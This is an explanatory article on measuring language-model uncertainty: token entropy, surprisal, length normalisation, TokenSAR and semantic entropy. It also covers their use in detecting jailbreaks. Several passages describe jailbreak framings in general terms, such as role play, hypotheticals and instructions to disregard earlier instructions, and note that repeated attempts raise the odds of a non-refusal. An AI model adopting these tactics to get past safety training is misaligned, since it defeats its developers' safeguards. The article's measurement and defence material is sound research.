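# Token entropy and semantic entropy in language models: measuring uncertainty, and its role in making and detecting jailbreaks

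## Output probabilities, refusals and jailbreaks

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token, or fragment of text. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probabilities carry information about uncertainty, since sometimes nearly all of the probability falls on one token and sometimes it spreads over hundreds. Entropy, a quantity from information theory, expresses that spread as a single number.

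Researchers mostly use measures of a model's uncertainty to predict which of its answers are wrong. They also use them in work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give an answer its developers trained it to withhold. The recurring questions in that work are how to measure uncertainty, how attackers and defenders use the measurements, and what the measurements reveal about the model. All three depend on how a model gets from a prompt to an answer.

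### From a prompt to an answer

The first step is to cut the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. An early tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-3 model, for instance, splits the word "tokenizer" into "token" and "izer". Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, often 100,000 or more. At each position the last layer of the network outputs one real number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so a function named softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

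p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the user or provider sets. Suppose only two tokens matter, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 1, or odds of 9 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, or probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, which gives 81 to 1, or about 0.988 and 0.012. The ranking of the tokens stays the same.

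The software then samples one token at random according to these probabilities. Many systems trim the list first. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold p. Each later distribution depends on the text so far, so one different draw near the start can change the rest of the answer. This is the main reason the same prompt yields different answers.

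At a temperature of 0, the software by convention always takes the most probable token (greedy choice), so the answer should never vary, but in practice it does. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, was given the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different completions, which were all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

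The cause is that computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on the server's load and affects the order of the additions. When two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a difference in the last digits can change which one ranks higher. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the relevant routines with versions whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

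That fix slows inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which describes a deterministic mode for the open inference software SGLang, reports an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with 61.5% for the first implementation. The same mode lets a user fix the random seed of each request, which makes even answers drawn at a temperature above 0 repeatable. When researchers study uncertainty by asking a model the same thing several times, the variation they see at a temperature of 1 reflects the model's probabilities, but at 0 it reflects rounding on a busy server.

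### Shannon entropy

Claude Shannon's measure takes a list of probabilities and returns their average unpredictability:

H = − Σ p(i) ln p(i)

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. Some papers use the logarithm to base 2 and report bits instead; one nat is about 1.44 bits. For two options with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the first contributes 0.9 × 0.105 = 0.095 and the second 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230, so the entropy is 0.325 nats. Four equally likely options contribute 0.25 × 1.386 each, so the entropy is 1.386 nats, the natural logarithm of 4.

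Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln K, when K options are equally likely. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the maximum is about 11.5 nats. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely options that would be just as unpredictable, which is more intuitive. This number is about 1.4 in the first example and 4 in the second.

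A reported entropy value depends on the chosen temperature and on what counts as an option. With the same network and prompt, the pair of tokens above has an entropy of 0.325 nats at T = 1, 0.562 at T = 2 and 0.066 at T = 0.5. The formula applies equally well to next tokens, to whole answers as strings, or to groups of answers that share a meaning, as in semantic entropy. The same model on the same prompt can have high entropy over one of these and low entropy over another.

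### Refusals and jailbreaks

A model that has only learned to predict text will continue a harmful request as readily as any other. Developers therefore train the model further to curb harmful outputs, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. They fine-tune it on examples of good responses and apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The training data for refusals can be as simple as questions paired with refusals. *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025) starts from such pairs and lengthens each refusal, so that the model first describes the intent of the request, then checks it against categories of harm such as violence or self-harm, and only then declines.

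A model generates a refusal token by token, from the same softmax as any other answer. Training raises the probability that the model refuses a harmful request, but not necessarily to 1. If a model refuses a certain prompt 95% of the time, for example, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of producing at least one answer that is not a refusal. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden answer, therefore means little unless the study also states how many tries it allowed and who or what judged the answers.

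NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack that aims to get around restrictions on a model's outputs, such as its refusals. "Direct" means the attacker is the user who types the prompt. The definition excludes indirect prompt injection, where the attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the model later reads, and attacks that remove refusals by retraining the model.

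A safety-trained model refuses a plainly stated harmful request by default. A jailbreak puts the same request in a framing such as role play, a hypothetical scenario or an instruction to disregard earlier instructions. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats this as a failure of invariance, in which the output moves away from refusal when the wording changes but the intent stays the same. The defence it proposes pairs 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful test prompts, with jailbreak versions of the same requests, and trains the model to answer each jailbreak version with the refusal it already gives to the direct request.

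If a study compares jailbreaks only with harmless chat, a detector can score well by reacting to the harmful topic or to the odd framing. The study can distinguish these explanations by also including direct harmful requests and harmless role play.

### Missing knowledge and many good answers

High entropy has at least two possible sources. The model may lack the knowledge to answer (epistemic uncertainty), or the question may have several good answers (aleatoric uncertainty). According to *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025), a language model's output distribution tends to flatten when the model does not know an answer, but a model that does know can still produce varied responses because the question is ambiguous or several phrasings are equally right.

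Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, make the distinction exact. Let p be the model's distribution over distinct answers and p* the true one, i.e. how often each correct answer occurs in the world's text. Total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The left side is the cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that the model gives to answers drawn from the true distribution. H(p*) is the entropy of the true distribution, which depends on the question and not on the model. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one, so it is the term that reflects missing knowledge.

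One test question asks for a component of the fire triangle. Heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct and occur about equally often in the data, so the entropy of the true answer distribution, H(p*), is 1.1 nats. A model that gives each of these answers a probability of one third matches the true distribution almost perfectly, and its epistemic uncertainty is close to 0. If the model spreads its probability equally over three candidate birthplaces for a person, only one of which is right, its epistemic uncertainty is ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, even though its output entropy is the same as for the fire triangle question.

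Tomov and colleagues prove that this holds in general. For any distribution p that a model outputs over K answers, the true distribution might be p itself, which makes the epistemic part 0. It might instead put all its probability on the answer that the model rated least likely. That answer has a probability of at most 1/K under p, so the epistemic part is then at least ln K. The model's output is p in both cases, so no function of p alone can distinguish them.

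Entropy does work when each question has one right answer, and the same paper explains why. A flat distribution gives little probability to any answer, including the right one. Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee. A model that gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.325 nats whichever is right, but its epistemic uncertainty is 0.105 nats if the likelier answer is right and 2.303 if it is wrong. Confident mistakes are rare only because the model performs well on average.

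How much this matters in practice depends on the test. Tomov and colleagues report that existing methods perform almost at random on questions with several valid answers. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) found a smaller drop in *Why Don't You Know?*. They wrote 539 questions in three versions each (one right answer, several right answers, too vague to answer) and ran 16 uncertainty methods on five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1. Their score measures how well a method discards bad answers first, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than discarding at random. All 16 methods scored lower on questions with several right answers than on those with one. Mean token entropy, the average entropy over the positions of an answer, fell from 0.593 to 0.405. The two results probably differ because the papers count errors differently. The judge in the second study accepted any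 valid answer, so a model could still give plainly wrong answers for entropy to detect.

The vague questions show that the two-way split is a simplification. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) classes the uncertainty in a question such as "Who won the championship in 2024?" as aleatoric, whereas Goloburda and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate source of uncertainty because the user can remove it by clarifying. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) goes further, arguing that the boundary depends on the setting. Two classes that overlap on one feature may separate once a second feature is available, in which case the uncertainty that looked irreducible was due to missing information.

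A model can be certain to refuse a request and still have high token entropy. Suppose it always refuses but is equally likely to open with an apology, a statement that it cannot help, or a warning. Its entropy at the first token is 1.1 nats. A second model that is equally likely to give one fixed refusal or one fixed harmful answer has an entropy of 0.693 nats. The first model is safer in this example despite its higher entropy, so the entropy value is hard to interpret without knowing what the possible outputs are.

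### Hidden states, probes and detector scores

Anyone who runs an open model can inspect its internal computation as well as its output probabilities. At each layer and token position, the network holds a vector of activations called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states without changing the model. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) used simple linear probes on a smaller model to predict at which tokens a much larger model would be more confident. They used the larger model as a stand-in for the truth, so they treated its extra confidence as a sign of knowledge the smaller one lacked. The probes were accurate, and those trained on one kind of text also worked on others. Hidden states can therefore help distinguish a model's lack of knowledge from unpredictability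 in the text, which output entropy alone cannot do, at least to the extent that a larger model is a fair proxy for the truth.

A jailbreak detector gives each prompt a score and flags prompts that score above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of jailbreaks it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that the detector scores a random jailbreak above a random harmless prompt, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

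AUROC is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it summarizes performance across all thresholds, and a deployed detector uses only one. Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%. Even that rate may be too high. If traffic contains 100,000 harmless prompts and 100 jailbreaks, a detector that catches every jailbreak at that rate also raises 1,000 false alarms, so ten out of eleven alarms are false.

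## Measuring entropy over tokens

Token entropy is Shannon's formula applied to the model's next-token distribution at one position t:

H(t) = − Σ p(v) ln p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v, given the prompt and the answer so far, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that token entropy describes a position in the text, not the word that ends up there. If the same word appears twice in an answer, once where many others would have fitted and once where it was almost inevitable, the entropy is higher in the first case.

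### Entropy and surprisal

Surprisal is the negative log probability of the token that appeared, and entropy is the expected surprisal. If two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, drawing the likelier one gives a surprisal of 0.105 nats and drawing the rarer one gives 2.303 nats. The entropy is 0.325 nats whichever token is drawn, and this equals the average surprisal over many draws.

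For a single answer, surprisal and entropy can differ a lot. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the lowest surprisal, so the surprisal at each position is at most equal to the entropy. In the example above, it is about a third of the entropy. A study that scores greedy answers by surprisal will therefore report lower numbers than one that scores the same answers from the same model by entropy.

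Calculating surprisal requires only one probability per token, whereas calculating entropy requires the whole distribution, which companies that sell access to closed models rarely provide.

### From one position to a whole answer

The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. Sequence entropy is the average of that sum over every answer the model could give:

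H(Y | x) = − Σ P(y | x) ln P(y | x)

The chain rule of entropy breaks this down by position:

H(Y | x) = E[H(1)] + E[H(2)] + E[H(3)] + …

E stands for the average over all the ways the answer might have begun before that position, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose an answer has two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. After A the second token is certain, and after B there are four equally likely options. The first position contributes 0.325 nats to the sequence entropy. The second contributes an average of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1.386 = 0.139 nats, so the total is 0.464. Adding up the token entropies along a single answer instead gives 0.325 nats if it starts with A and 1.711 if it starts with B.

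Nobody can calculate sequence entropy exactly for a real model, because it is an average over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^50 possible strings of ten tokens. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020), which deals with machine translation and speech recognition, describes two ways to estimate it from a sample of answers. One averages the answers' surprisals. The other adds up the token entropies along each answer and averages the totals. Without length correction, both estimates approach the true sequence entropy as the sample grows.

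The two estimates differ when the sample is small. In the two-token example, a single sampled answer has a surprisal of 0.105 nine times out of ten and 3.689 otherwise. The corresponding summed token entropies are 0.325 and 1.711, which average to the same 0.464 but lie much closer together. Malinin and Gales therefore expect the entropy-based estimate to be more stable with few samples, while the surprisal-based one is noisier but more sensitive to the particular answers sampled. Rare answers cause most of the error in both estimates, because they have very high surprisals and a small sample will usually miss them.

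### Length normalisation

Every token adds surprisal, so long answers look uncertain just because they are long. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 5 tokens has a total surprisal of 0.53 and an answer of 50 tokens has 5.27. The usual correction divides the total by the number of tokens, which gives 0.105 in both cases. The exponential of this mean surprisal is the perplexity, which is 1.11 here.

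Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, note that correcting for length works in practice but has little theoretical justification. They interpret it as assuming that an answer's expected uncertainty does not depend on its length. This is sometimes roughly true, but it fails on a quiz dataset such as TriviaQA, where the reference answers are short and longer answers are more likely to be wrong.

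The length-normalised score of an answer, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, also has a mathematical drawback. *MARS* (2024), which proposes a different scoring function, acknowledges that these scores do not form a probability distribution. If a model gives a one-token answer and a four-token answer a probability of 0.5 each, the normalised scores are 0.5 and 0.84, which add up to 1.34. An entropy computed from such scores does not measure the spread of any distribution the model samples from. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) recommends raw probabilities for tasks with short answers and normalised ones for long answers, whose raw probabilities become extremely small.

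Length normalisation does not reliably improve results either. *TokUR* (2025) tests it on three sets of maths problems, where the task is to spot incorrect reasoning. Normalisation consistently lowered the AUROC of the paper's own method and of plain log-likelihood, and a baseline that used only the length of the answer was competitive. Length was a useful signal on these problems, so dividing by it removed useful information.

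Summing entropy over tokens can give misleading results in work on refusals. A stock refusal is usually much shorter than a full answer, so the raw sum can separate refusals from other answers by length alone. If a study reports only summed scores, readers can't tell whether the differences reflect uncertainty or length.

### One name for several quantities

Papers often use "predictive entropy" to mean summed surprisal. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) define it that way in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, as do Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, which builds a jailbreak detector on it. The name is fair when researchers average the sum over several sampled answers, because the average estimates sequence entropy, but the sum for one greedy answer is just that answer's surprisal.

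The label "length-normalised" is also ambiguous. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) uses "length-normalized entropy" for the average of the token entropies over one answer. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025), a paper on length bias, calls the same quantity mean token entropy. Duan and colleagues use length-normalised predictive entropy to mean an average of surprisals.

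| Quantity | Calculation | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | Token entropies averaged over one answer | "Mean token entropy" (*UNCERTAINTY-LINE*); "length-normalized entropy" (*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*) |
| Summed surprisal | Surprisals added over one answer | "Predictive entropy" (Duan and colleagues; Rubenbauer and colleagues) |
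| Mean surprisal | Summed surprisal divided by the number of tokens | "Length-normalized predictive entropy" (Duan and colleagues) |
| Sequence entropy | Summed surprisal averaged over all possible answers | "Predictive entropy" (Kuhn and colleagues); "total uncertainty" (Malinin and Gales) |

### Weighting tokens by meaning: TokenSAR

A plain sum or mean weights every token equally, but some tokens matter much more to an answer's meaning. In an example from Duan and colleagues, a model answers a physics question with "density of an object". Nearly all of the meaning is in "density", but "of" can contribute a very large share of the uncertainty.

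Their remedy, TokenSAR (the letters stand for "shifting attention to relevance"), works in three steps. The first is to delete each token of the answer in turn and let a separate language model rate, from 0 to 1, how similar the shortened text is to the original. The token's relevance R(i) is 1 minus that similarity. The second step divides each relevance by the total, so that the weights w(i) add up to 1. The last step multiplies each token's surprisal by its weight and adds up the results:

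TokenSAR = Σ w(i) × (− ln p(i)), with w(i) = R(i) / Σ R(j)

Here p(i) is the probability of the i-th token given everything before it. Suppose three tokens have surprisals of 0.1, 2.0 and 0.3, and weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The score is 0.01 + 0.40 + 0.21 = 0.62, compared with a plain mean of 0.80. The score is lower because the second token, which was the most surprising, carried little of the meaning.

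To check that the problem is real, Duan and colleagues generated ten answers per prompt with OPT-13b, an open model, on a set of conversational questions. Most tokens had low relevance, and these tokens together accounted for most of the total surprisal.

Reweighting tokens gave a modest gain. On two question sets and four open chat models of 13 to 33 billion parameters, TokenSAR reached an average AUROC of 0.678 at telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.644 for mean surprisal and 0.675 for summed surprisal. The mean is the fairer comparison because TokenSAR's weights add up to 1. The sum may have scored almost as well as TokenSAR because the study counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference, which penalises long answers. A variant that compares several sampled answers with one another scored 0.727, so measuring agreement between answers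 helped more than reweighting tokens.

### How entropy is spread over an answer

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, measured how unevenly entropy is distributed across the tokens in a long piece of reasoning. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, generated over a million tokens at a temperature of 1 while working on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. About half of the tokens (50.64%) had an entropy below 0.01 nats, which means the model had almost no uncertainty about which token to produce. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672 nats, which is close to the entropy of a fair coin toss (0.693).

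The researchers then ranked tokens that occurred more than 100 times by their average entropy. Words that connect or redirect an argument, such as "however", "because", "thus" and "wait", ranked highest, along with words that introduce a premise, such as "suppose" and "assume". Word endings, fragments of code and pieces of mathematical expressions ranked lowest. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forks" because the reasoning can go in different directions at these points.

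They tested that interpretation by setting one temperature for the forks, the positions with an entropy above 0.672, and another for all other positions. Lowering the temperature at the forks hurt the model's AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the forks gave far better results than raising it elsewhere, where a higher temperature could make the model write nonsense.

Part of this result follows from how temperature works. Where the model already gives one token a probability of 0.999, lowering the temperature changes almost nothing. Raising it to T = 2 cuts the odds from 999 to 1 to about 32 to 1, so the model picks a wrong token about 3% of the time, which is enough to ruin a response thousands of tokens long. The damage from lowering the temperature at the forks is more informative, because it suggests that the variety there helped the reasoning and wasn't just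 a matter of style. However, the result comes from one model on competition mathematics, and it doesn't show that every high-entropy token is a decision.

The uneven spread also makes averages over a whole answer hard to interpret. If a model is equally likely to refuse or comply at its first token and certain of every token after that, its mean token entropy over 100 tokens is 0.007 nats, which looks like near-total confidence. Measuring only the opening tokens would preserve the signal, so the detector by Rubenbauer and colleagues uses only the first ten.

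### Effects of temperature and training

Entropy depends on the temperature, but researchers can generate an answer at one temperature and score it at another. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* has the model generate its answer greedily, then feeds the finished text back through the model in a single pass and records the full distribution at every position. Even a deterministic answer then has a meaningful entropy. If the software applied a temperature close to 0 before returning the probabilities, every entropy would be close to 0.

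Training on human preferences can also shift the measurement by moving probability onto a few favoured phrasings. Rubenbauer and colleagues' results for Llama 2 7B Chat may be an example. The model's average TokenSAR score was 0.01 on plainly harmful requests, all of which it refused, and 0.14 on harmless ones. They attribute low scores of this kind to a default refusal phrase that the model produces with high confidence. But the pattern doesn't hold for Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 94% of the harmful requests and scored higher on them (0.23) than on the harmless ones (0.16).

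These comparisons are between prompts within a finished model, so they can't isolate the effect of training, which would require comparing the same model before and after. Wang and colleagues did this for a different kind of training, reinforcement learning in which a program checks whether the answer is correct. In answers written by a trained Qwen3-14B, they marked the 20% of positions where the model's entropy was highest. Over 86% of these positions were also in the top 20% for the base model before this training. The training therefore left most of the high-entropy positions unchanged, but preference training has a different target and might not.

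### Access to log-probabilities

Even with an open model, the software doesn't always return the full distribution by default. For example, a developer in *Add scores output from TGI* says that Hugging Face's serving software normally returns only the most likely tokens at each step. For closed models, the provider's programming interface (API) returns at most the log-probability of each chosen token (its surprisal with the sign reversed) and those of a few alternatives.

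OpenAI's interface lets users request up to 20 alternative tokens, which is enough to calculate surprisal but not exact entropy. If the returned tokens cover 99% of the probability, the missing 1% contributes 0.046 nats if it belongs to a single token and 0.161 if it is spread evenly over 100,000. If 10% is missing, the contribution can be as high as 1.38 nats under the same even spread, more than the entropy of most positions in the Qwen3 data. Truncation therefore causes the largest errors for flat distributions, which are the ones an uncertainty measure is supposed to find.

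In late 2026 access at OpenAI is patchy. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main API, lists log-probabilities as an optional output. What a developer gets depends on the model and the settings:

- The original GPT-5 models reject the request, with an error message saying that reasoning models don't support it. These are models that write out hidden reasoning before they answer.
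- GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 return the log-probability of each chosen token if the developer turns reasoning off, as users found in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. Requests for two or more alternatives caused server errors on several of these models, although one user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4.
- GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 return an empty list if the developer also requires the answer in a fixed data format, according to the user who opened the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*.

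The latest model in these tests is GPT-5.4. The earlier models provided log-probabilities only when reasoning was off. OpenAI also lets developers turn reasoning off in GPT-5.6, but that doesn't guarantee that log-probabilities are available.

Google offered this feature but is now withdrawing it. Dong (2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025 (*Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). About a year later, a developer, J_Kvt, asked on Google's forum why the newest models no longer returned them (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The reply was that this is intended for all 3.X models. Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them for J_Kvt, but a user in another thread reported that they had stopped working on 2.5 as well (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*).

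*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) describes two workarounds for closed models. The first is to sample the next token many times and count how often each option appears. The second is to run the answer through an open model and use its probabilities, but these measure the open model's uncertainty about the text, not that of the model that wrote it.

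Uncertainty is also harder to measure in reasoning models, even when log-probabilities are available, because the uncertainty of the whole output includes that of the hidden reasoning, by the chain rule. A model might generate a thousand tokens of reasoning that could lead to either compliance or refusal, then assign high probability to each token of its answer. The visible answer would have low entropy in every run, even if half the runs ended in a refusal.

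### Different wordings count as uncertainty

Even with perfect access to the model, all these measures would have the same main defect. They count different wordings of one answer as uncertainty, as with the model that always refuses but varies its opening words.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of France. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Its sequence entropy is 0.94 nats. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the probabilities and the sequence entropy stay the same, although the model now gives the right answer 90% of the time. Counting the two phrasings of the right answer as one outcome lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

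TokenSAR does not solve this because it scores one answer at a time, though it can give "It's" a low weight. If "Paris" is a single token, its weight is 1 and its score is 0.693 whether a rephrasing or Rome has 40% of the probability.

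## Measuring entropy over meanings

Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how the model's probability spreads over the groups. A model that always refuses but varies its opening words can score close to 0 if the grouping treats its refusals as one answer. Kuhn and colleagues at Oxford introduced the measure. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues later revised it and tested it on a larger scale in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

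Semantic entropy is meant to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with the random seed. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong.

### Grouping answers by meaning

The procedure starts with sampling several answers to the same prompt. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten at a temperature of 1, with top-p sampling at 0.9 and a limit of 50 candidate tokens per position. They draw one more at a temperature of 0.1 and treat it as the model's best answer. They use the ten answers to measure uncertainty and check the extra one to determine whether the model got the question right.

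The next step is to group answers that mean the same thing. Two answers go into the same cluster only if each entails the other, which means that if either one is true, the other must be true as well. "She was born in Paris" entails "She was born in France", but the second doesn't entail the first, so they go into different clusters.

A separate language model makes these judgements. It labels each pair of answers as entailment, neutral or contradiction, once in each order. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised for this task. Farquhar and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5, whose labels agreed well with those of human raters. Both teams include the question with the answers, because "Paris" on its own is not a claim and so entails nothing.

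The program builds the clusters one answer at a time. The first answer starts a cluster. The program compares each later answer with one member of each existing cluster, adds it to the first cluster that passes the test in both directions, and starts a new cluster if none does. Checking only one member per cluster assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but the program makes only nine comparisons if nine of the answers agree and the one that differs doesn't come first.

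### From clusters to an entropy

The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. Semantic entropy is Shannon's formula applied to those sums:

p(c) = Σ p(s), over every answer s with meaning c

SE = − Σ p(c) ln p(c), over every meaning c

As with sequence entropy, researchers can only estimate semantic entropy from a sample of answers. The simpler estimator, discrete semantic entropy, needs only the number of answers in each cluster. It uses each cluster's share of the sample as the probability of that meaning.

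Suppose a model, asked ten times for the capital of France, answers "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times, "The capital is Paris" twice and "Lyon" once. If each wording counts as a separate answer, the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 1.280 nats. Grouping the three wordings that mean Paris gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.325 nats. The difference of 0.955 nats comes from variation in wording.

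The main estimator in the 2024 paper uses the probabilities of the sampled strings instead of counts. It adds up the probabilities within each cluster and divides each sum by the total over all clusters. If the model gives the four strings above probabilities of 0.35, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, the Paris cluster sums to 0.65 and the Lyon cluster to 0.05. Dividing by their total of 0.70 gives cluster probabilities of 0.929 and 0.071, and the semantic entropy is 0.257 nats.

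In practice, Farquhar and colleagues use length-normalised probabilities, which need not add up to 1. Dividing each one by their total makes them add up to 1 but does not recover the model's own probabilities. For the equally likely one-token and four-token answers in the earlier example, this gives 0.373 and 0.627, so the longer answer gets too much weight.

The formula printed in the 2023 paper instead averages −ln p(c) over the clusters with equal weight. For two clusters with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 1.204 nats, although the true entropy is 0.325. The 2024 formula weights each cluster by its probability, as the definition requires. Values from the two formulas are therefore not comparable.

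### Clustering errors

To check the clustering, Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand. DeBERTa was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages.

With so few answers, one wrong judgement can change the entropy a lot. If the program separates "The capital is Paris" from the other seven Paris answers, the shares become 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.802 nats. If it groups Lyon with Paris, the entropy falls to 0.

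Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where their own method failed. Llama 2 Chat 70B was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the answers fell into different clusters and the method wrongly predicted a confabulation. Entropy over strings was low and gave the right prediction. The difference between the two answers might matter to a historian of broadcasting, so no fixed clustering rule can suit every question.

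Transitivity can also fail, because the entailment model makes mistakes and ordinary language is vague. The clusters may then depend on the order of the answers. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, counted pairs of answers whose cluster assignments conflicted with the entailment model's own labels. On TriviaQA, with five short answers per question, they found an average of only 0.03 to 0.04 such pairs per question. This count excludes cases where the label itself was wrong.

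### The 2024 test

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions:

- TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions;
- SQuAD, whose questions come from Wikipedia passages;
- BioASQ, which covers the life sciences;
- NQ-Open, a collection of real Google searches;
- SVAMP, a set of elementary maths problems in words.

The experiment used 400 test questions from each of five tasks, without any accompanying passages, because the models made too few mistakes when they had the passages. The six models were Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion, which gave 30 combinations of model and task. The models answered in single sentences, and GPT-4 compared each model's best answer with the reference answer.

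The study compared semantic entropy with three other scores. Naive entropy uses the same length-normalised probabilities without clustering. P(True) is the probability the model gives to its best answer being true when prompted with up to 20 solved examples, followed by its own sampled answers. Embedding regression trains a probe on the model's final hidden state to predict whether the answer will be right.

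Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations, compared with 0.691 for naive entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for embedding regression. The AUROC for semantic entropy ranged only from 0.78 to 0.81 across model families and sizes. The discrete version performed about as well, and it can be used with closed models that return no probabilities.

Embedding regression did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. Semantic entropy needs no training, so it avoids this problem. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues thought it might become more competitive in very capable models.

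They regard their figures as a lower bound because the AUROC counts every wrong answer as a case to detect, including errors that the model repeats in every sample, which semantic entropy cannot detect. They also calculated the accuracy of a system that declines to answer the questions with the highest entropy. Across rejection thresholds, semantic entropy gave the best accuracy on the remaining questions.

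### Long texts

The basic method suits answers that make one claim, but a biography makes many, and two biographies of the same person can agree on some claims and differ on others. Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't solve this, because the new sentence might describe the person's family where the old one described their profession. The entropy would then reflect the order in which the model presents facts.

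Farquhar and colleagues therefore turn each claim back into questions:

1. A language model splits the text into single factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim could answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, as briefly as possible.
4. The program clusters the three answers together with the original claim and calculates the discrete semantic entropy.
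5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

The test used GPT-4 biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false. Checking each claim required 18 new answers, or 2,700 in total, as well as writing the questions and testing the answers for entailment.

GPT-4 often declined to answer these questions for lack of information. If more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "not available" or "unknown", the researchers set the entropy to its maximum. Without this rule, a model that consistently said it didn't know would have had low entropy, as if it were sure of the fact. Clusters of non-answers, including refusals on safety grounds, therefore need to be interpreted differently from clusters of answers.

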